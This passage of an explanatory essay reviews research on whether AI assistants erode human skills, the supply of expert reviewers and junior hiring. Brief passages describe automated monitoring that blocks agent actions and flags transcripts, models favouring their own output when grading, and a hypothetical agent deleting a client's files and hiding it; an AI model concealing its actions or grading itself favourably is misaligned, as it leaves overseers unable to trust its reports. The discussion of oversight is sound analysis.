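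Taking over is harder than routine work because something is usually wrong with the plant by then. The operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand all day. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. After only watching for a long time, the experienced operator may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from the last correction.

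Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

The paper argues from earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its point about manual skill applies less well to LLM assistants than its point about knowledge, since an engineer rarely has to take over from an agent within seconds. But most engineers who now check an agent's steel frame designs learned to do so by designing frames themselves, which their successors may not do.

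Two different things could therefore go wrong. Novices may never form a skill, and experts may lose one.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two small tasks using Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. A randomly chosen half could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

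The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The reported gap of 17% is therefore in percentage points, and the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the others'. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4%, which doesn't quite match. Either way, the gap is too large to put down to chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

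The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is a skill supervisors badly need. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The trial was small, though, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss of skill than their chat assistant did, because users of agents spend less time thinking about what to ask, but they did not test this.

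### Students who learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some of the students use AI, and about 70% of those did.

On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the difference was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), which could be chance (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the AI group. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the first difference to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

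The two trials' results probably differ partly because the participants had different goals. The students' main task was to learn, and they had a fixed time for it, while Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. Most technical work resembles the programmers' task, since clients pay for a working program and not for what the programmer learned from writing it.

### More evidence of a cost

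*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials that recruited 1,222 people, with results analysed from 1,058. In each trial, one group practised with an assistant and then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did three final problems alone.

The first trial, on fractions, probably exaggerated the harm, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second trial instead screened people with a test beforehand. People who had practised with AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

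The adults probably tried less hard once the assistant was gone, since ten or fifteen minutes with it could hardly have made them forget how fractions work. In the first and third trials, people who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. But a supervisor who gives up on a check will miss the same error as one who never knew how to do it.

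The longest record comes from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't track who uses AI, so Yao inferred AI use from habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

Among active users not linked to either of two elite contests that ban AI, those whose habits looked more like AI use improved less. A one standard deviation increase in this pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. These users progressed more slowly than others, but the result doesn't show that anyone lost skill. Among users linked to the contests, who had passed qualifying rounds without AI, there was no clear relationship between the pattern and improvement. Yao suggests that those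 rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice.

The inference about AI use is weak. The habits did not change sharply when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out. The difference between older and newer users was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to get the answer right first time. Something else may have changed in how people practise.

### Asking for explanations or for answers

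How people used the assistants may explain much of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had an AI assistant and sorted these programmers into six groups.

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
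| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Those who asked only about concepts took no longer than those who gradually handed over the coding.

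The student trial shows a similar split. Of the students who used AI, 61% used it only to support their own work, mostly by asking for explanations, and they still had a small advantage on the test a week later. Another 9%, probably only about half a dozen people, had AI do the work for them. Graders rated that group's essays far above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone when the group wrote again without AI.

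None of this proves that asking for explanations helped. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who ask for explanations may already be more able or more interested. The second trial by Liu and colleagues shows how much such choices can matter. The 37 people who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. AI can't explain that difference, because neither group used it. The two groups had scored about equally on the pretest, so similar scores beforehand don't rule out differences in ability or interest.

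Experiments that randomly assign the kind of help are better evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

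Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments, including that one, that randomly steered people towards learning from the same AI tool. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores, so the design of a tool and the instructions that come with it can affect what people learn. The experiments don't show exactly why, since a student can click through hints without thinking or study a finished answer carefully.

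*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which some of the 124 participants could buy clues from a simulated helper that was always right. People who spent a larger share of their time trying before they asked for help improved more. After the analysis controlled for that time, the number of clues they bought made no clear difference. This suggests that working alone helps people improve, but participants chose how long to try, and the differences between the randomly assigned groups were weak.

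### Do experienced professionals lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software that flags possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the details. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the software.

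A fall of six percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it because it compared two periods, and the season or the mix of patients may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned that other factors might explain the result.

A newer study found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

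| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. When they no longer had it, their results were about the same as before they started using it, after adjusting for differences between patients, so they had neither gained nor lost measurable skill.

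This study was not randomised either, and it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase. The whole group was also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some harm.

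Two shorter papers are also reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that training with AI was associated with better examinations later. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study, calls that study's results a reassuring signal. On balance, the colonoscopy evidence justifies watching for a loss of skill but doesn't establish one.

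Relying on AI may affect skill in desk work differently from skill in spotting growths on a screen. Yao summarises a three-month randomised experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers, who draft technical documents. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. A senior lawyer can presumably see what is good in the assistant's draft and learn from it, while some juniors may just copy it.

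That is encouraging for experts, but Bainbridge's argument is about what happens over a career. Three months may be too short for a skill built over 20 years to fade.

### What if the tool is always there?

A common reply is that losing a skill doesn't matter if the tool that replaces it is always available. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and few programmers could write machine code, but their bridges and programs are no worse as a result.

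The reply is right about many skills, but not about the skill of catching the tool's own errors. A programmer who forgets where a bracket goes can ask an assistant or look it up, and Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because such slips are easy to fix. But if an assistant wrongly assumes that a floor beam has fixed ends, having it available won't help an engineer who has forgotten that light bolted plates let the ends turn, because the engineer would have to suspect a problem before asking about the connections.

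People can safely forget long division because calculators almost never get it wrong. Yao similarly argues that losing routine skills looks harmless only if AI is always available and reliable. In one experiment Yao cites, consultants using GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. GPT-4 is now very old and current models would probably do better on that task, but they have limits too.

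Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because people can't make certain decisions well enough, the person watching it can't check each decision either. At most, they can judge whether the results are acceptable. This suggests that supervisors most need to keep the skills required to judge results. An engineer can leave the arithmetic to the software but still has to know roughly how large the bending moment in a beam should be, what the calculation assumes, and how such beams fail.

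Assistants may become as dependable as calculators for some jobs, and then paying to maintain the old skill would be wasteful. But a company can't judge well when a job has reached that point if nobody there can recognise the assistant's errors. Training is also much easier to stop than to restart, because a new expert may take ten years to develop.

### Ways to keep the skill alive

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can produce rare faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. In an engineering office, people could do one job a month without AI, or look for errors a colleague has planted in an agent's work. Bainbridge did not test her suggestions. Most of the practices with experimental evidence change how people use the assistant.

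| Practice | Participants | Later results without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of solutions | School students | No detectable loss, compared with a 17% drop with ordinary GPT-4 |
| A tutor that guides the learner in steps | Learners | No better than ChatGPT |
| A set sequence of prompts | Learners | 0.78 standard deviations higher |
| Compulsory note-taking | Secondary-school students | 0.13–0.14 standard deviations higher |
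| Written advice on using AI | Learners in two experiments | 0.22 standard deviations higher in one, no gain in the other |
| A charge for each clue | Adults solving puzzles | Possibly a small benefit |

These experiments mostly tested people who were there to learn, so an employer can't assume the same methods would work for engineers with a deadline. Written advice is the cheapest option, but results are mixed. Anthropic points to the learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, which are designed to build understanding, but it did not test them in its trial.

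Making people struggle isn't always useful. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which direct feedback made them far more likely to revise their work than questions that only prompted reflection did. A mixture of the two worked best. The trial measured revisions rather than lasting skill, but it suggests that a beginner who gets only questions may stay stuck.

A rule against using AI also needs enforcement. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, roughly a quarter to a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A company that wants its staff to practise without an assistant will probably have to switch it off while they do.

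The company also has to test people's skills without AI, because work done with AI can hide a loss of skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people did worse afterwards than their results with help would have predicted. Fan points out that usage data have the same limitation, since they show people using the expertise they already have but not whether anyone is gaining more. North Carolina requires engineers to be able to reproduce results without AI, but somebody still has to test whether they can. The company could plant known errors in work that people review without AI and track whether the share they catch falls from year to year.

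Beginners also need work to practise on. Yao cites research on robotic surgery, in which the expert at the controls no longer needed much help from trainees, so trainees could not learn in the usual way. Agents can likewise take over the small jobs that junior engineers used to learn on, and if firms also hire fewer juniors, there will be fewer people to become expert reviewers. A firm could have its juniors design some floor beams by hand and then compare their answers with an agent's. This would be slower, and a competitor might hire the engineer after the firm had paid for years of training.

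## Should these tools be treated as collaborators or as replacements for workers?

Agents can already take over many of the tasks in a technical job, but most jobs still need a competent person to direct the agents and check their work. This doesn't determine how employers will use the tools, or which arrangement is safest and best for workers. People who debate whether the tools are collaborators or replacements often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

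Suppose an agent can design everything in a footbridge except the foundations. A firm with ten engineers could keep all ten and take on more bridges, or keep four to design the foundations and check the agent's work. The agent has the same abilities either way. The firm with four engineers may make more money, but it is more likely to run out of time for checking. Even if an agent learned to design foundations, the law might still require an engineer's seal, so some jobs could remain after the technical need for them is gone.

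### Tools that extend skilled workers

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions is good evidence for the view that assistants extend what skilled people can do. Users who knew the subject succeeded more often, and Anthropic concludes that coding agents do not substitute for domain expertise. The agents seem to reduce the need for a coding background, so an accountant can now build a tool she would once have asked a programmer for. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. On this view, people who know their subject become more valuable because they can direct more work with the same knowledge.

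But usage data leaves out workers who have been replaced. If a company replaced three junior programmers with one senior engineer and an agent, the study would show only an expert using the agent successfully. The study also excluded non-interactive use, in which nobody steers the agent as it works. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of all activity, and replacement would be most likely to show up there. Even in the accountant's case, a programmer lost the commission to build the tool.

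### Whole jobs, with human review as the bottleneck

The same company has published one of the strongest cases for the opposite view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that once Claude's code is as good as people's, engineers will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will limit the pace of the whole company. People would still choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up. Anthropic thinks models may acquire that kind of judgement too.

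Its evidence includes 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, but the improvement between models is more informative.

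Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies that within a year there will be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. She calls the extrapolation naive, so the forecast warrants caution, but the possibility is worth taking seriously when planning a ten-year career.

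Code review is already a visible bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much with the same care. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, which would take that engineer more than 45 hours to read.

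Anthropic's remedy is to automate more of the review, so Claude now reads every proposed code change. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful because experienced engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

### A tool cannot answer for its work

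Some critics object to "collaborator" as well as "replacement". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools under human control and stop presenting them as teammates. A computer can't take responsibility for a mistake, and calling it a teammate encourages people to trust it as if it could. Tools under human control can still be highly automated. One of his examples is the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

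*Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Evans, Robbins and Bryson, 2023) points to a difference in power. Collaborators have roughly similar standing, but an AI system at work pursues goals that someone else chose, and the employer usually owns or controls it. If an agent logs every question an engineer asks, the engineer may confide in it as a colleague and later discover that the manager reads the log.

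These are good reasons to avoid the word "collaborator" in contracts and safety procedures, where it could make it unclear who must check the work. But renaming the tool will not do much by itself. The radiologists who followed wrong AI advice and the testers who approved dangerous commands trusted the software too much, even though nobody had asked them to treat it as a colleague.

### A choice about design

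*Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2023) argues that companies and governments can steer AI towards tools that make workers more capable instead of tools that merely do their work more cheaply. It points out that the US tax system taxes hiring people more heavily than investing in software, so a firm may automate a job even when the software is hardly better than the worker. Among other changes, the paper proposes evening out those taxes.

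Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that workers lose bargaining power to a machine's owners when the machine imitates them closely enough to replace them. If it lets them do something new instead, he argues, their employer still needs them and they can ask for a share of the gains.

The same model could power two different products for the floor beam. One would calculate the beam and issue the drawing. The other would flag that the request omits the end connections and prompt the engineer to confirm them. The second would probably be safer today and would also keep the engineer in practice.

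A developer selling a general-purpose agent can't control whether customers use it to assist workers or replace them. An engineering firm that prefers to use it as a collaborator may lose work to a competitor that replaces workers and charges less. Governments, insurers and large clients have more room to choose, because they can set conditions for everyone who bids. If full automation eventually becomes cheaper and safer, however, insisting on human involvement would protect jobs but expose the public to higher costs and more risk.

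### Do people and AI do better together?

A common argument for collaboration is that a person and an AI system will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, a common scale for combining results from different tests.

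| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

In experiments, AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination looked more promising for making something, such as a text, than for deciding between fixed options, though only about a tenth of the results came from tasks that involved making something. The experiments are dated, since most used systems much weaker than today's, but the reason for the losses probably still applies.

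Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 decisions right and a person alone would get 70. The person reviews the system's answers, corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones, and replaces 9 of the 90 right ones with wrong ones. The pair gets 90 + 4 − 9 = 85 right, which is better than the person but worse than the system. In general, a reviewer who has the final say improves accuracy only if

d / f > a / (1 − a)

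where d is the reviewer's detection rate, f is the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules, and a is the system's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 99%, the ratio must exceed 99.

The engineering students rejected 92% of wrong solutions and 21% of right ones, a ratio of about 4.4. If every rejection had turned a wrong solution into a right one or a right one into a wrong one, their reviews would have improved accuracy only if the system was right less than about 81% of the time. So as a system improves, good reviewers can start to lower its accuracy even if their own skill stays the same.

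The formula, however, gives all mistakes equal weight and applies only if rejecting an answer means reversing it. In technical work, a reviewer can instead send a calculation back with a question. A false alarm then takes an hour to resolve, but catching a real error may prevent a floor from failing. This kind of human review is much easier to defend than a right to overrule the system on instinct.

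Newer results are mixed, as the formula would predict. People who consulted a fairly accurate model did worse than the model alone, but reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments improved them.

The best recent evidence for collaboration is METR's investigation, from August to October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research across Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

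Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What can agents do without help?

Epoch AI tested the replacement claim by trying to automate its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same context as a new employee and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

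The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the criteria Epoch applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The criteria the models missed may also cover the hardest part of the job, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of it.

In November, Hong reported that newer models again failed to meet the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so telling a model to keep revising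 until it is satisfied may not help much.

Epoch's test may make replacement look further away than it is. Before the October round, the researchers removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The test is also strict in allowing only one attempt without feedback, since managers often send back a new employee's first draft.

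Anthropic's figures seem to support the opposite view. Its securities filing reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

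Anthropic built the index from a sample of about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The 26% is a rough estimate because models can be biased towards their own work. But that bias would need to have grown enormously in six months to explain the rise from under 1%.

Epoch's and Anthropic's results are compatible. Epoch tested whether a model could deliver finished work without help, while Anthropic measured how much of the work Claude did while people set goals and supervised. A model can write 90% of the code even if none of its projects would have been acceptable without the instructions and the remaining 10% that people supplied. Agents also get unusually quick feedback in software, because they can run tests. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* answers "no", based on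 early evidence from another Epoch test.

The supervision behind Anthropic's 26% is largely automated. In August, its monitoring software examined more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Other software checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but only the 50 or so most urgent, one in 2,000, go to a person. People can probably read 50 transcripts carefully, but their expertise protects the company only if the software picks the transcripts that most need their review.

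On small, clearly specified tasks, models now outperform some qualified people. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with 12 licensed junior accountants, working without AI, on four simplified accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude was right in all 20 attempts and took under 10 minutes each time.

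Barton works for Mercor, which recruits experts to help train and test AI models and so has an interest in such comparisons. The sample is also very small, and someone had already turned each job into a question with a definite answer. But junior staff do a lot of this kind of work, so the result matters for hiring even if no model can run an accounts department.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

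*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used payroll records to follow employment in the United States by age and occupation. After generative AI became widespread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% in relative terms. Older workers in the same occupations did better.

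A relative decline of 13% is measured against a comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 13% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment rose by 10% in the comparison group and fell by 4% in exposed jobs, the relative decline would be 1 − 0.96/1.10, or about 13%. Much of that gap could come from jobs that firms never advertised.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports that the decline was larger in occupations where AI does the work than in those where it assists. This fits the economists' argument that design matters. The same paper describes a study in which Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI. From 2023, these firms cut early-career hiring by 22%. Both studies suggest that senior workers have an advantage because of tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience and rarely write down.

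Neither study randomly assigned AI to firms, and other explanations are plausible. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford researchers tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm and repeating the analysis without technology firms. These checks help a good deal, but a firm might still freeze hiring for programmers and not for receptionists, for reasons unrelated to AI.

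A hiring freeze also affects the youngest group first. People leave the 22-to-25 group every year by turning 26, and only new hires replace them. Meanwhile, the number of older workers can hold steady or rise without any change in how much the firm values experience.

The study of job advertisements has a similar weakness, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from other firms in many ways. Its timing is also a problem, because assistants could do only a small part of a junior's job in early 2023. Managers who cut hiring because of AI must have acted mostly on what they expected it to do later.

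Overall employment has changed much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and total employment, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. Both findings can be true because a fall in junior employment may not show up in a national total. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports a rise in job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed.

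AI has probably contributed to weak junior hiring in the most exposed jobs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Most of the data come from before agents could finish a day's work, and an expert quoted by Coast FM said that economic statistics run some months behind.

Assistants could also lead firms to hire more juniors, since each would produce more for the same salary. In a large field study of customer support, novices and less skilled workers gained far more from an assistant than experienced workers did. But these juniors might still struggle to supervise the assistant, because inexperienced radiologists using AI performed almost as well as experts only when the AI was right.

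### Who becomes the next expert reviewer?

If firms stop hiring juniors, they eventually run out of people who can check the agents. Suppose a firm has 40 engineers who can review designs and loses 5% of them a year to retirement and other employers. A new engineer takes ten years to reach that level. If the firm stops hiring juniors today, those it already employs will keep qualifying and replace the reviewers who leave, so the number of reviewers stays at 40 for ten years and only then starts to fall.

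Two years later the firm has 36 reviewers, somebody notices the decline, and it starts hiring juniors again. The first of them will be ready in year 22, when the firm will have about 22 reviewers left.

Each firm also has a reason to leave the training of juniors to others, because it saves money now and can hire experienced people from competitors later. This stops working once most firms do it, because too few juniors are being trained. Professional bodies and governments could share the cost of training, as they do in medicine, where hospitals train doctors who may later work elsewhere.

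Firms may, however, need fewer reviewers in 22 years. If agents had halved the need by then, 22 reviewers would be enough. AI could change so much in ten years that an engineering student who trains for a decade to check drawings finds that nobody wants the service. Anthropic expects Claude's code to be better than its engineers' within a year. Keeping every junior post to supply future reviewers would be expensive and probably unfair to the juniors, who would bear much of the risk.

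More reliable agents don't necessarily reduce the need for expert reviewers, because that need depends on how much work the agents produce as well as the share that requires review. If output rises eightfold, that share must fall to an eighth of its previous level to keep the amount of review the same.

A firm that trains too many reviewers wastes some salaries, but one that trains too few may need a decade to recover. That justifies training a modest number as insurance, especially in fields where errors can kill people, but not giving juniors routine work that an agent does better. Juniors could instead practise without AI and sit with a senior colleague during real reviews, although we don't know whether this would produce equally good reviewers.

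### Is an assistant like an intern?

Many people advise treating an assistant as an intern, a comparison that NSPE's ethics board also makes. The comparison leads to sensible habits: a manager gives an intern clear instructions, keeps them away from the live customer database, and reads their work before it reaches a client. If an intern's beam calculation is wrong, the engineer who sealed it is still responsible.

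The comparison with an intern works less well for deciding what to check. Interns tend to struggle with hard problems and manage easy ones, and they often hesitate or look worried when a task is beyond them. A manager can therefore check the difficult parts and trust the rest.

An assistant may get the difficult parts of a task right and something trivial wrong. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind people in some areas. He writes that these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. They are presumably also harder to check for.

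A supervisor usually knows more than an intern about every part of the job. The accountant with the Python script doesn't have that advantage over her LLM assistant, so the advice to treat it as an intern doesn't help her with the half of the work she doesn't understand.

Interns also learn from correction. If an engineer explains once why light bolted plates let the ends of a beam turn, a good intern will remember it on the next project and may start noticing related problems. An assistant given the same explanation may repeat its mistake in the next session unless someone adds the correction to its instructions. The next model may not need that instruction, or may handle it differently.

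An intern knows that deleting a client's files and hiding it may mean losing the job and a reference. An employer can switch an agent off or change its permissions, but can't make it answer for what it did. The supervisor therefore has to rely on limits and checks rather than on the agent's sense of duty.

Agents also differ from interns in the scale of their mistakes. Three interns in an office may make three different mistakes, and each works slowly enough for someone to follow. An agent can repeat one wrong assumption in 400 calculations in a morning, and other firms using the same model may be making the same mistake that day. A reviewer who finds one bad end connection should therefore check all 400 calculations for it, rather than correct only that one.

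When a manager corrects an intern's beam designs, the intern also learns, and after a few years may be able to review other people's designs. Correcting an agent's design may improve the instructions it is given, but it does not train another engineer.
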